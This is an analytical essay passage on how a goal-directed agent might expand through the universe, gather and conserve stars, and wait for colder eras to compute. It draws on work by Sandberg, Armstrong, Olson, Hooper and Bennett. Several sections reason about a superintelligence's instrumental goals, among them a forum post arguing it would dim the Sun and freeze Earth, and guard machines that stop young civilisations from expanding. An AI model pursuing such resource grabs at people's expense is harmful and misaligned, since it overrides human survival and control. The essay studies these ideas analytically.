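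Borders might not stay where they formed. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation can defend its territory, but acknowledge that this could be false. If attackers had the advantage, arriving first would do very little to secure territory. A border would become permanently safe only once the groups of galaxies on either side had lost contact.

Rivals could also give an agent a reason to expand even if it had no use for more matter. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that two civilisations might both prefer an empty universe, yet each might settle it first for fear of what the other would do. They could fill it with inactive probes that only prevented anyone else from taking over. An agent that wanted only its 32 paperclips would have to weigh the risk of sending probes against the risk of letting a rival arrive.

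### Why no one has arrived

If nearly every capable agent expands, others should probably have reached us already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies are close enough for probes launched from them to have arrived by now. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have come from 2.6 million galaxies if they were launched two billion years ago, and probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have come from 388 million if they were launched five billion years ago. We have seen no visitors, which suggests that capable civilisations are extremely rare, that few of them expand, or that we can't see the ones that do.

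The faster a civilisation expands, the less time others have to see it coming. If it starts at distance d and spreads at speed v, the first light from its expansion reaches us after a time d/c and its probes after d/v. A civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light would be visible for only about 10 million years before it reached us, compared with a billion years at half the speed of light.

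Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) adds that our existence rules out some possibilities, because a civilisation that began close enough and early enough would already have filled our galaxy, and we would probably not be here. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, found that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if they had already filled a substantial part of the universe.

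Expansion might also be quiet. Ord points out that a civilisation could hide by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity could no longer warn anyone outside its final territory. A patient civilisation would lose little by waiting. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations is evidence that bright ones are rare or absent, but does not rule out machines that spread without using much of each galaxy's power. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore much better evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion than against fast or quiet expansion.

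### Colonies that can never report back

Even without rivals, an agent would lose contact with most of what it settled. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works this out by treating the 16.6 billion light years that light can still travel as a budget. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far during the trip. Each signal sent between the colony and home uses another R. If n signals are to pass between them, the colony can be no farther away than

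Rₙ = v × 16.6 / (1 + vn) billion light years

With n = 1, a colony must be close enough to send one message home. The share of the settled volume within that distance is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 26 per cent of the speed of light, colonies in half of the settled volume can never send a message home. As the speed approaches that of light, this share rises to seven-eighths.

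This undermines Bostrom's example of an agent that cares only about its home planet. Olson argues that colonies beyond R₁ would be worth nothing to such an agent, because neither their calculations nor their materials could ever get back to it. They would also be useless as defences, because by the time a colony was founded there, a rival in the same place could no longer reach the planet. An agent with a purely local goal would therefore have a reason to stop expanding at R₁.

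Speed is also less useful to an agent that needs reports back from the places it reaches. With stopovers, expanding at 99 rather than 50 per cent of the speed of light would give it about eight times as much matter in total, but only about three times as much matter close enough for reports to return.

Conversations would have to be even shorter. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and at most about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an agent whose goal requires continuing contact gains little from expanding far beyond one supercluster. This reason to stop doesn't apply to an agent that values happy minds or beautiful structures wherever they exist.

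But that agent would have to trust its colonies to keep its goal for billions of years without supervision. Ord warns that their values could drift so far that something very different replaced the original civilisation. Bostrom expects agents to guard against this, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its successors share it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenged part of this reasoning, arguing that abandoning a goal does not mean failing to take a necessary means to any goal the agent still has. Even if they are right about what rationality requires, an agent that cares about distant results could still build safeguards into its probes before launching them.

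The travel plan affects how reliable those safeguards have to be. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights need only two or three generations of replicators, so the goal has few chances to change. An agent that stopped every 300 million light years would need about 27 generations to settle galaxies 8 billion light years away. Stopovers let slow probes reach farther and protect them from dust, but they would also give the goal many more chances to drift.

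Olson points out that goal drift would not necessarily stop the expansion, which would continue if the colonies in each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. Competition could even favour the colonies that spread and consume fastest. For the agent that launched the first probes, this would be a failure, because most of the reachable matter would be used for goals it had not chosen.

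## Gathering and conserving stars to keep one connected system

An agent could avoid both lost contact and goal drift by keeping everything it values inside one system that gravity holds together. Some goals would require this. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that values knowledge only when all its parts share it. Another example is a calculation in which every step needs results from every part. An agent with such a goal would also prefer a compact system, because a signal takes about 326 million years to cross a large supercluster but less than 10 million to cross the Local Group.

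### What gravity will hold

A galaxy's pull weakens with distance, while the outward push of dark energy grows. Every mass can therefore hold onto objects only within a certain radius. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, calculated this radius for objects that now move with the general expansion. To keep an object at distance r, a structure needs a mass of at least

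M = 3 × 10¹² r³

where M is in solar masses and r is in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). An object twice as far away needs eight times the mass to hold it. The Milky Way's own radius of influence is about 2.3 million light years. Computer simulations matched the formula to within about 10 per cent.

The nearest large cluster of galaxies, Virgo, is about 16 megaparsecs away. It would need a mass of roughly 10¹⁶ solar masses to keep the Local Group gravitationally bound to it, but Busha and colleagues put its actual mass at no more than 10¹⁴. Even an estimate of 7 × 10¹⁴, which includes the matter around Virgo out to our distance, is too small by a factor of about 17.

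In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb studied the same question with a simulation that began from the observed positions of nearby galaxies. The Local Group is now falling towards Virgo relative to the general expansion, but in the simulation the expansion carries the two apart. Large structures stop growing within about 30 billion years, and Virgo crosses the event horizon about 88 billion years from now. The Milky Way and Andromeda merge into the only massive galaxy left within reach.

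Busha and colleagues estimate that the Local Group will become completely isolated about 160 billion years from now, slightly later than Ord's estimate, because they use a larger horizon.

A whole region will stay together if its density today is at least 18.6 times the cosmic average for matter. *The Limits of Bound Structures in the Accelerating Universe* proposes defining a supercluster as a region that will stay together in this way. The Milky Way does not belong to any supercluster by that definition. An agent that started here and gathered no matter from outside the Local Group would have only the group's 2.3 × 10¹² solar masses, most of it dark matter.

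### The most that one observer can process

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated an upper limit on how much such an agent could gain by bringing in energy from outside. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines spreading out at almost the speed of light. The machines would turn any matter they found into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the radiation home.

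The expansion of the universe reduces the energy the agent can collect in two ways. Only an eighth of the matter inside the horizon is close enough to send anything home, as in Olson's calculation for colonies founded at nearly the speed of light. The beams also lose energy on the way, and Krauss and Starkman put the fraction that arrives at an eighth. The agent therefore receives 1/64 of the energy in the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. At the de Sitter temperature, that is enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

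In the integral, the matter thins out as space expands, but its volume stays fixed. Counting each kilogram only once changes the factor from 1/64 to about 1/22 and roughly triples the limit, which makes little difference on this scale. If the agent converted only the mass of the Local Group, it could process about 1.6 × 10¹¹² bits. Gathering matter from beyond the Local Group could therefore multiply the total computation over its lifetime by nearly 100 million.

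The agent might instead leave the matter where it is, build computers there and have them send back only their answers. This avoids the loss of energy in transit, but each computer has to finish while its answer can still get home. If x is its distance as a fraction of the distance to the horizon, it has a time of

t = (1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x]

The following figures use Krauss and Starkman's simplified universe, in which the horizon is 14 billion light years away and 1/H is 14 billion years.

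| Distance today, in billions of light years | Share of beamed energy that reaches home | Time for a local computer to work, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 89% | 31 |
| 3.5 | 67% | 15 |
| 5.6 | 33% | 6 |
| 7.0 | 0 | 0 |

Krauss and Starkman assumed that each distant computer runs at the fastest speed quantum mechanics allows for its energy. Even so, all of them together process only about a sixth as many bits as a central computer, which has unlimited time to use what it receives. The result reverses if dark energy grows denser with time, because the horizon then gets hotter and computing early takes less energy than computing late. For w = −1.2, the distant computers together process up to 10¹⁰ times as many bits as the central one.

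The limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 1/200 of the entropy of the event horizon. That entropy equals the number of bits an agent could erase at the de Sitter temperature if it used all the energy inside the horizon, including dark energy. Matter makes up only about 30 per cent of this energy, and the agent can gather only 1/64 of the matter's share. Multiplying the two fractions gives about 1/200.

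Storage space is a much looser constraint than energy. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, an earlier paper by Ćirković and Radujkov, estimated that one solar mass, fully converted to energy, could process about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits at today's background temperature. The same mass could hold at most about 10⁷⁷ bits, a limit based on the surface area of a black hole.

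### Sending the mass home

An agent that needs matter for memory as well as energy would want to bring back the matter itself. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much it could collect with the best possible rocket, which turns part of its cargo into light and uses the light as exhaust. The share that arrives is

m₁/m₀ = √[(1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)]

where v is the speed needed to overcome the expansion. That speed increases with distance, and also with the time the agent's machines take to get there. By this formula, about 65 per cent of the matter arrives from 4.3 billion light years away and 31 per cent from 7.2 billion. Nothing arrives from beyond 8.2 billion, which is almost exactly Olson's limit for a colony that can still send one message home.

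The agent ends up with 2,705 times the mass of a model supercluster, which is 7.7 per cent of all the mass it could reach. About 82 per cent of the reachable mass is too far away to send back, and about 42 per cent of the rest survives the journey. The model supercluster is about 150,000 times as massive as the Local Group, so an agent that started in the Local Group would multiply its bound mass by about 400 million.

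These figures are optimistic because Sandberg and colleagues leave out the fuel needed to stop and part of the effect of acceleration, and assume that the rockets can use dark matter and thin gas. If they can't, the yield falls by a factor of about 100, to a few dozen superclusters, and the rockets lose more energy climbing out of the gravity of distant clusters. An agent whose goal did not require contact could use the other 92 per cent of the reachable mass without moving it.

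### Moving stars with their own light

Both schemes depend on turning matter completely into radiation, which nobody knows how to do on a large scale. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, asked what an agent could gather using only the light of the stars it moved. It would surround each star with a Dyson swarm and use the collected power to push the star towards home. If all the power went into the star's motion, its speed after a time t would be

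v = √(2Lt/M)

where L is the star's power output and M its mass. A star like the Sun would reach 1.2 per cent of the speed of light in a billion years. This is about the speed at which expansion carries away galaxies 160 million light years from us.

Hooper found that the best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun, because heavier stars burn out before they arrive and lighter ones are too dim to accelerate fast enough. Even a star of 0.4 solar masses gives off only 3 per cent as much light as the Sun, so it accelerates much more slowly. With a top speed of 10 per cent of the speed of light, the agent could collect suitable stars from as far as about 160 million light years away, and with a top speed of 1 per cent, from about 65 million. At the higher speed, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight available 30 billion years from now as it would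 otherwise.

Hooper did not specify an engine. The simplest design, the Shkadov thruster, is a giant mirror that reflects a star's light in one direction. Light carries so little momentum that the Sun would gain at most about 20 kilometres per second in a billion years, which is enough to cancel the expansion of space over a distance of only a million light years. Hooper therefore suggested using part of the star, or another star, as propellant.

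But a rocket shares its energy with its exhaust. If an engine throws out a mass m in one burst and leaves a star of mass M, only m/(M + m) of the energy goes into the star's motion. A Sun-like star that threw out a tenth of its mass would reach about 0.4 per cent of the speed of light in a billion years, a third of Hooper's figure. Lingam and Loeb (2020), in *Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way*, calculate that a star could reach 1 per cent with an exhaust only a few times faster than the star's escape speed, but it would use up nine-tenths of its mass. They also describe the Star Tug, a design that mines a star for propellant. At 20 per cent efficiency, it could reach 10 per cent of the speed of light in about 10 billion years. Hooper's speeds are therefore possible in principle, but the agent would have to use up stellar mass to reach them, and his estimated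 gain does not subtract that mass.

Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, raised a different objection. Sun-like stars shine for only about 10 billion years, so they would not power a civilisation for long after the stars arrived. Stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass can last 10 trillion years, but they are too dim to move themselves fast enough. Loeb suggested that a civilisation move to a cluster of galaxies instead, because gravity has already gathered the equivalent of about a thousand Milky Ways in each one. Virgo is the nearest, and the Coma cluster is six times as far away.

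Moving to the cluster is a much better first step for an agent that needs connection but has no attachment to its birthplace. It has to move only its machines and memory, and it can still gather stars around the cluster afterwards. An agent whose goal concerns the Earth or the Milky Way does not have this option. Loeb's point about short-lived stars also matters less to an agent that can get energy from matter without fusion, because a burnt-out star still has nearly all its mass.

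### Star lifting and dimming the Sun

Once an agent has a fixed stock of stars, it may want to make them last. It could do this by star lifting, which means removing gas from a star to lower the pressure in its core and slow fusion. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated that keeping the sunlight on Earth constant as the Sun aged would require removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas a year, roughly 2 per cent of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. This would extend the Sun's 10-billion-year main lifetime by 10 billion years if the gas stayed inside Earth's orbit, or by 6 billion if it left the solar system. The work would take between 0.03 and 3 per cent of the Sun's power.

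A more aggressive programme would remove gas ten times as fast, using at most a third of the Sun's energy output, until the Sun became a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass. Such a star mixes its gas thoroughly, so it can burn fuel that would otherwise never reach the core. The agent could keep it shining for about 50 trillion years by feeding the stored gas back and removing the waste. Scoggins and Kipping concede that storing so much gas in a stable orbit would be extremely difficult.

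In a post on the forum LessWrong, SC2_Alexandros (2025) called such measures "near-certain instrumental goals" for any long-lived superintelligence that values survival. The site marked the post as below its standard for new users, but the argument is a natural extension of instrumental convergence. According to the post, escaping sunlight is energy the agent can never recover, so the agent would dim the Sun to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present brightness. Even an agent told to preserve humanity for as long as possible would do this, and would freeze the Earth as a result.

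Sandberg and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in 2017. They calculated that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass during its main lifetime, so an agent able to convert mass into energy would have little reason to interfere with the star. Both figures for the waste are correct, but how much the waste matters depends on what else the agent can do with matter.

| How the agent gets energy | Yield, as a share of the mass used | Uncollected starlight, compared with that yield |
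|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fusion only | 0.7% | about 10% |
| Dropping matter into a non-spinning black hole | 5.7% | about 1.2% |
| Dropping matter into a black hole with the fastest possible spin | 42% | about 0.16% |
| Complete conversion | 100% | about 0.07% |

The gap widens when gas from dead stars forms new ones. Sandberg and colleagues cite calculations that hydrogen will eventually make up about 20 per cent of ordinary matter, compared with about 70 per cent in a young star today. An agent limited to fusion would lose about 70 per cent of its fuel if it let this happen. An agent that could convert matter completely into energy would lose about 0.35 per cent of its mass, and could still use the helium and heavier elements.

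The dimming of stars is therefore urgent only if the agent depends on fusion for energy. That is a weak assumption for an agent that can move stars, since matter falling into black holes powers the brightest objects in the universe.

Even an agent limited to fusion would not have to freeze the Earth. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so leaving it alone would mean giving up no more than a hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that star lifting could also prolong the Earth's habitability. The danger to people comes from an agent that values their survival too little to spare one star. Such an agent might take the Sun apart whatever energy source it used, because the Sun contains nearly all the solar system's matter.

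An agent that needs matter to build memory would lose more of it to black holes than to starlight. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 per cent of the gas that forms stars ends up in black holes. The agent could reduce this by adding dust to gas clouds, which makes the clouds cool faster and break into smaller stars. In a galaxy like ours, this would take roughly three Earth masses of dust a year.

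### What astronomers could see

Large-scale gathering by mass conversion would be hard to hide. Sandberg and colleagues point out that it would turn a noticeable fraction of entire galaxies into radiation, and that scattered light would probably reveal it even to observers inside the region. With Hooper's method, Dyson swarms would hide nearly all the stars below about twice the Sun's mass in a region at least tens of millions of light years across. Some of those stars would be moving and have bright exhausts.

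Dyson swarms that use starlight for other purposes would warm up and glow in the infrared. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, searched for this glow in 19,617 nearby galaxies. They concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of such galaxies could be turning starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at about 300 kelvin. But they excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of Dyson swarms could have the same colours.

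Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, dealt with this problem by modelling the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy together. They fitted 129 galaxies at 24 wavelengths, including some of the kinds that Huang, Tao and Zhang had excluded. None showed evidence of a swarm. When they tested the method by adding artificial signals to the data, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. Because the sample was small, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

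A galaxy undergoing Hooper's harvest might pass these tests. Its swarms would put much of their energy into exhaust instead of heat and cover mainly the dimmer stars, which produce a small share of a galaxy's light. Curtis and colleagues describe work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on galaxies whose swarms hide only the dimmer stars. Such galaxies would look unusually red in the infrared, and those still forming stars would look unusually blue in the ultraviolet. Detailed spectra can also show whether a nearby galaxy is missing its lighter stars.

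Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for the motion of stars directly. Lingam and Loeb found no confirmed star moving faster than 1 per cent of the speed of light. The fastest they list moves at about 0.6 per cent, and a close encounter with the galaxy's central black hole can explain its speed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars*, searched Gaia space telescope data on 406,984 stars for steady acceleration. They found that at most about 12 stars per million could be accelerating at more than 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared. An engine that strong would bring a star to 1 per cent of the speed of light in under 400 years. Hooper's engines would take most of a billion years, and their average acceleration would be about one two-millionth of Gaia's limit. That is close to the Sun's acceleration as it orbits the galaxy,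 so a star early in such a journey would be very hard to detect.

Star lifting would leave subtler signs. Scoggins and Kipping suggest looking for unusually strong stellar winds, dips in brightness as stored gas passes in front of a star, and old clusters with too many small stars. Removing gas can also change a star's spin, so the age estimated from its rotation might differ from the age estimated from its internal vibrations.

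## Expanding first and computing later in a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argued that an agent wanting to compute as much as possible should expand early, then use almost none of the matter it has gathered until the universe is much colder. They called this aestivation, the zoological term for sleeping through a hot summer. Dyson's hibernating agent alternates between thought and sleep forever, whereas an aestivating agent sleeps through one warm era and then computes until its energy runs out.

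Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this idea as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. They suggested that older civilisations may already have settled our part of the universe and may be waiting for it to cool. An agent could follow the same plan for its own reasons even if no alien has ever done so.

### Why a joule might be worth saving

The argument runs as follows:

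1. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits.
2. By Landauer's limit, the least energy this takes is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings.
3. The background radiation is the coldest heat sink available everywhere, and its temperature halves about every 12 billion years.
4. This cooling ends in about 1.4 × 10¹² years, when the radiation reaches the de Sitter temperature.
5. A joule saved until then can erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule spent today.

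On these figures, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy in the cold era, would power more erasures than the whole observable universe could power now. Waiting can therefore add more computation than expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes would give an agent about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster, which is tiny next to the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting. An agent that always wants more computation would expand and wait, because the two gains multiply. One with a bounded goal might stay at home and wait, though Sandberg and colleagues warn that this is risky if expansive rivals exist.

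### What limits the gain

A working computer warms itself, so it stays hotter than a very cold sky. If it uses energy at a rate P and radiates heat from a sphere of radius r, its temperature settles at

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4)

Here T_dS is the de Sitter temperature, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates. Sandberg and colleagues apply the formula to a civilisation the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 163 million light years. Running on one watt, it would stay at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, about 10¹⁹ times the de Sitter temperature. Using energy more slowly helps only a little, since an agent that uses the same energy 10,000 times more slowly can erase only ten times as many bits.

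They then work out three scenarios for an agent with about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, roughly the energy in the mass of a supercluster's stars. At the universe's current temperature of 2.7 kelvin, that is enough energy to erase about 7 × 10⁸⁴ bits.

| What sets the limit | Working temperature | Power | Running time | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protons decay, so the agent must finish first | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ as printed, but about 10⁹⁰ from the other figures | about 350,000 |
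| Quantum tunnelling causes most errors, so further cooling is no help | 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | about 3 × 10⁸ |
| The agent works near the lowest possible temperature until its mass runs out | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The copy of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues in Oxford's repository also has 10⁸⁰, but this must be a mistake. Multiplying the power by the running time and dividing by the energy per erasure gives about 10⁹⁰ erasures. If 10⁸⁰ were right, the agent would do better to use all its resources today.

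The factor of 10³⁰ applies only to the coldest scenario, in which a single erasure takes about 10¹⁷ years and the whole programme outlasts the largest black holes. The scenario at 10⁻⁸ kelvin requires protons to last more than 10⁴⁴ years, which some theories allow. If protons decay after 10³³ years, waiting multiplies the agent's computation by about 350,000. That gain is still large, and the agent can get it sooner. The sky will cool to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin in roughly 220 billion years, and after that the agent's own heat matters more than the sky's.

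An agent on this schedule would also lose almost nothing by starting now. Working at 5.7 × 10²¹ watts for 220 billion years would use less than a tenth of the Earth's mass, or about two parts in 10²² of the agent's fuel. Sandberg and colleagues reply that early work uses energy so inefficiently that it isn't worth doing even if the wait is short. That inefficiency is a strong reason not to spend much energy in the warm era, but almost any small benefit from being awake would justify spending a little.

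### The endlessly postponed splurge

If the universe cooled forever, with no lowest temperature, the agent could always double the amount of computation it could do by waiting another 12 billion years. No starting date would be best, and an agent that kept waiting for a better one would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

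The de Sitter temperature removes the paradox. Once the sky cools to that temperature, the agent gains nothing by waiting longer, while its matter keeps decaying and its stars keep escaping. It should therefore start computing at some finite date. It might reasonably start earlier, when the sky reaches the tunnelling limit of 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which Sandberg and colleagues expect in about 270 billion years. Even without a temperature floor, proton decay or the agent's own waste heat could still set a starting date.

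Dyson's agent escapes the paradox differently, by spending less energy in each successive period instead of saving it all for one occasion. An agent with a bounded goal would also start computing eventually, because the gain from another doubling would soon be too small to justify even a tiny risk of losing the fuel.

If dark energy grew stronger until it tore all structures apart, the agent would have to use its fuel before then. Sandberg and colleagues still think waiting would make sense, because measurements put any such end far in the future.

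### How patient the agent has to be

The number of erasures per joule grows as e^(Ht), where H is the long-run expansion rate, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. If the agent discounts future results at a rate δ, the present value of a joule used at time t grows as e^((H − δ)t). The agent gains by waiting only if δ is smaller than H, which means discounting each year by less than about one part in 17 billion.

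Few goals with any time preference would pass this test. At a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, it is still worth sending a probe to the Andromeda galaxy, but that rate is about 170,000 times too high for aestivation. An agent could be patient enough to settle other galaxies and still want to use their energy on arrival.

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect very patient civilisations. Only a patient one would begin projects that take millions of years, and a mature one should face fewer of the dangers that make the future uncertain. They also cite the philosopher John Broome's distinction between commodities, whose prices it makes sense to discount, and well-being, which it may not make sense to discount. A mature civilisation might also have little left to learn from the present universe.

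The most interesting reason given for waiting is that an agent can switch itself off in the meantime. If it discounts future value by the time it experiences, a trillion years of sleep adds no discount. This works only if the agent's goals depend on experienced time rather than calendar time. Sleeping doesn't help an agent that wants theorems proved by an early calendar date.

The risk of destruction has the same effect as discounting. If the agent has a constant chance h of being destroyed each year, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht), and waiting is worthwhile only if h is below H. This requires a half-life longer than 12 billion years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sandberg said that historical civilisations seem to collapse at a roughly constant rate, regardless of age. They have lasted far less than 12 billion years, but Sandberg suggested that a civilisation could protect itself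 by keeping copies that resettle any region where one fails.

Keeping copies protects an agent very well if the copies fail independently. Suppose each of n copies has a chance p of failing in a given century, and the survivors then replace the lost ones. The chance that all of them fail in the same century is pⁿ. If n grows in proportion to the logarithm of time, and fast enough, this probability shrinks so quickly that the agent has some chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result of this kind, though they accept that proton decay and tunnelling would eventually interfere. But copies of one artificial agent would share a design, so a flaw in it could destroy them all at once.

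### Keeping every part asleep

The plan also works only if every part of the agent follows it. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat a civilisation as a single decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton. In a civilisation with many members, the impatient ones might want to use the shared resources early. A single artificial agent starts without this conflict, but goal drift among its colonies could create it. The agent would therefore have to build the decision to wait into its probes. Sandberg raised a similar problem in the interview with 80,000 Hours, asking how someone could trust others to honour a contract to wake them in a trillion years.

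In a forum discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one commenter argued that evolution would defeat the plan. Replicators that quickly use up matter and energy multiply faster than those that save them, so the fast ones would soon dominate. This would seriously threaten a loose collection of colonies that vary and compete, but it would matter less to an agent whose copies rarely change and that can stop a fast-growing lineage while it is still small.

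### Why it must expand first and stand guard

An aestivating agent, which waits for a colder universe to do its computing, can't also put off expansion, because distant galaxies will be out of reach long before the universe reaches its lowest temperature.

An agent that plans to compute later has to settle its territory first, then protect it while dormant. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving autonomous machines to watch over the territory, stop invaders and keep any part of the agent from starting to compute early. The machines might also forbid young civilisations inside the territory from launching self-replicating probes. Where two mature civilisations share a border, they would probably have similar technology and forces. A defender could threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving an invader with nothing to gain.

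It is hard to judge whether defence would succeed. A defender can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can carry between galaxies. But an attacker with a large territory can call for reinforcements, and the forces it can direct at one point then grow with the square of the time since the call. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that defence seems to have the advantage on the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe eventually stops even signals from crossing between regions. New rivals could still arise within the agent's own group of galaxies.

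Critics in the forum discussion of Sandberg and colleagues also saw a contradiction. If an agent lets stars burn because the loss is trivial next to the gain from waiting, it should not mind when an impatient neighbour builds a few Dyson swarms. This objection works against policing small users of energy, but not against policing self-replicating ones, which could take the whole energy supply if left alone for long enough.

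Guards would give off some heat. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) points out that an aestivating civilisation still needs machines to monitor, maintain and compute in the present. Garrett expects efficient computers to sit in the cold outskirts of planetary systems. At 550 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the temperature is about 12 kelvin. Radiating one watt of waste heat there takes about 425 square metres of radiator, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at room temperature.

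Such machines would radiate heat at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths, which few searches have covered. Garrett calculates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal about 10²⁰ watts of this heat, roughly a four-millionth of the Sun's output, but a modest guard could easily use less. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a similar compromise in which a civilisation does most of its computing in a few efficient places and sends probes and archives, which take few resources, to nearby stars.

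### Negentropy as the scarce stock

Charles Bennett, whose work on reversible computing supports much of this argument, rejected its conclusion in 2019. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, written with economist Robin Hanson and physicist Jess Riedel, he argued that the original paper counts the wrong resource, because erasure uses up negentropy, the capacity of other things to take in entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any date, however warm the sky is.

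To find where the two arguments diverge, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel built a model with four components. A memory tape gradually fills with errors, and a machine erases it. An infinite heat bath, which represents the background radiation, cools on a fixed schedule, and a store of energy can do work but can't absorb entropy. The entropy of N random bits must therefore go into the bath, so erasing them takes NkT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the bath's temperature. The agent can erase more bits with the same energy by waiting for T to fall, as Sandberg and colleagues concluded.

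The conclusion depends on that odd store of energy, and the real universe is full of things that can absorb entropy. Suppose the agent has two insulated blocks at temperatures 6 and 2, in arbitrary units, each with a heat capacity (the heat needed to warm it by one unit of temperature) of C/2. The agent runs an engine between the blocks and uses the work to pump entropy out of its memory and into the cooler block. It can continue until both blocks reach 4.

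The entropy of the blocks has then risen by

(C/2) ln[4²/(6 × 2)] = 0.14C

so the agent has erased 0.14 C/(k ln 2) bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the calculation. More generally, a store with entropy S and maximum entropy S_max can absorb (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits, today or in a trillion years.

Each erasure still uses at least the energy that Landauer's limit requires at the temperature of the cooler block, but that energy stays in the blocks, where the agent can use it again once the sky is colder. The agent loses this opportunity only if it releases the heat into today's sky, which Bennett, Hanson and Riedel compare to eating the seed corn.

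The agent might also use a heat sink already colder than the sky. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a horizon temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, and Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that such black holes could serve this purpose. But they are so small that a machine at 10⁻⁸ kelvin could radiate less than 10⁻¹³ watts into one.

### When waiting does pay

Once both blocks are at 4, the agent can do no more work with them alone. It can still run an engine between the blocks and the sky. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat it draws into work, where T_R is the temperature of the blocks and T that of the sky. The fraction shrinks to zero as the blocks cool. Adding up the work and dividing by kT ln 2 gives the number of bits the agent can erase:

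N = (C / k ln 2)(T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Suppose the sky cools from 2 to 1. The results below are in units of C/(k ln 2).

| What the agent does | Calculation | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until the sky reaches 1 | 4 − 1 − ln 4 | 1.61 |
| Acts when the sky is at 2, and again when it reaches 1 | (2 − 1 − ln 2) + (2 − 1 − ln 2) | 0.61 |
| Acts at 2, then in ten small steps as the sky cools to 1 | 0.307 + 0.025 | 0.33 |

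If the agent acts early, heat escapes into a sky that is still warm, and the agent can't recover it once the sky is colder. If the agent keeps the blocks at the sky's temperature as the sky cools, it gains nothing after the first round and ends with 0.31. Sandberg and colleagues are therefore right that waiting is better when heat must go into the open sky.

The erasures the agent made while evening out the two blocks did not reduce its total. It erased 0.14 units then and 1.61 later, for a total of 1.76 (the two parts are rounded). The total would have been the same if it had left the blocks at 6 and 2 and done all its work when the sky reached 1.

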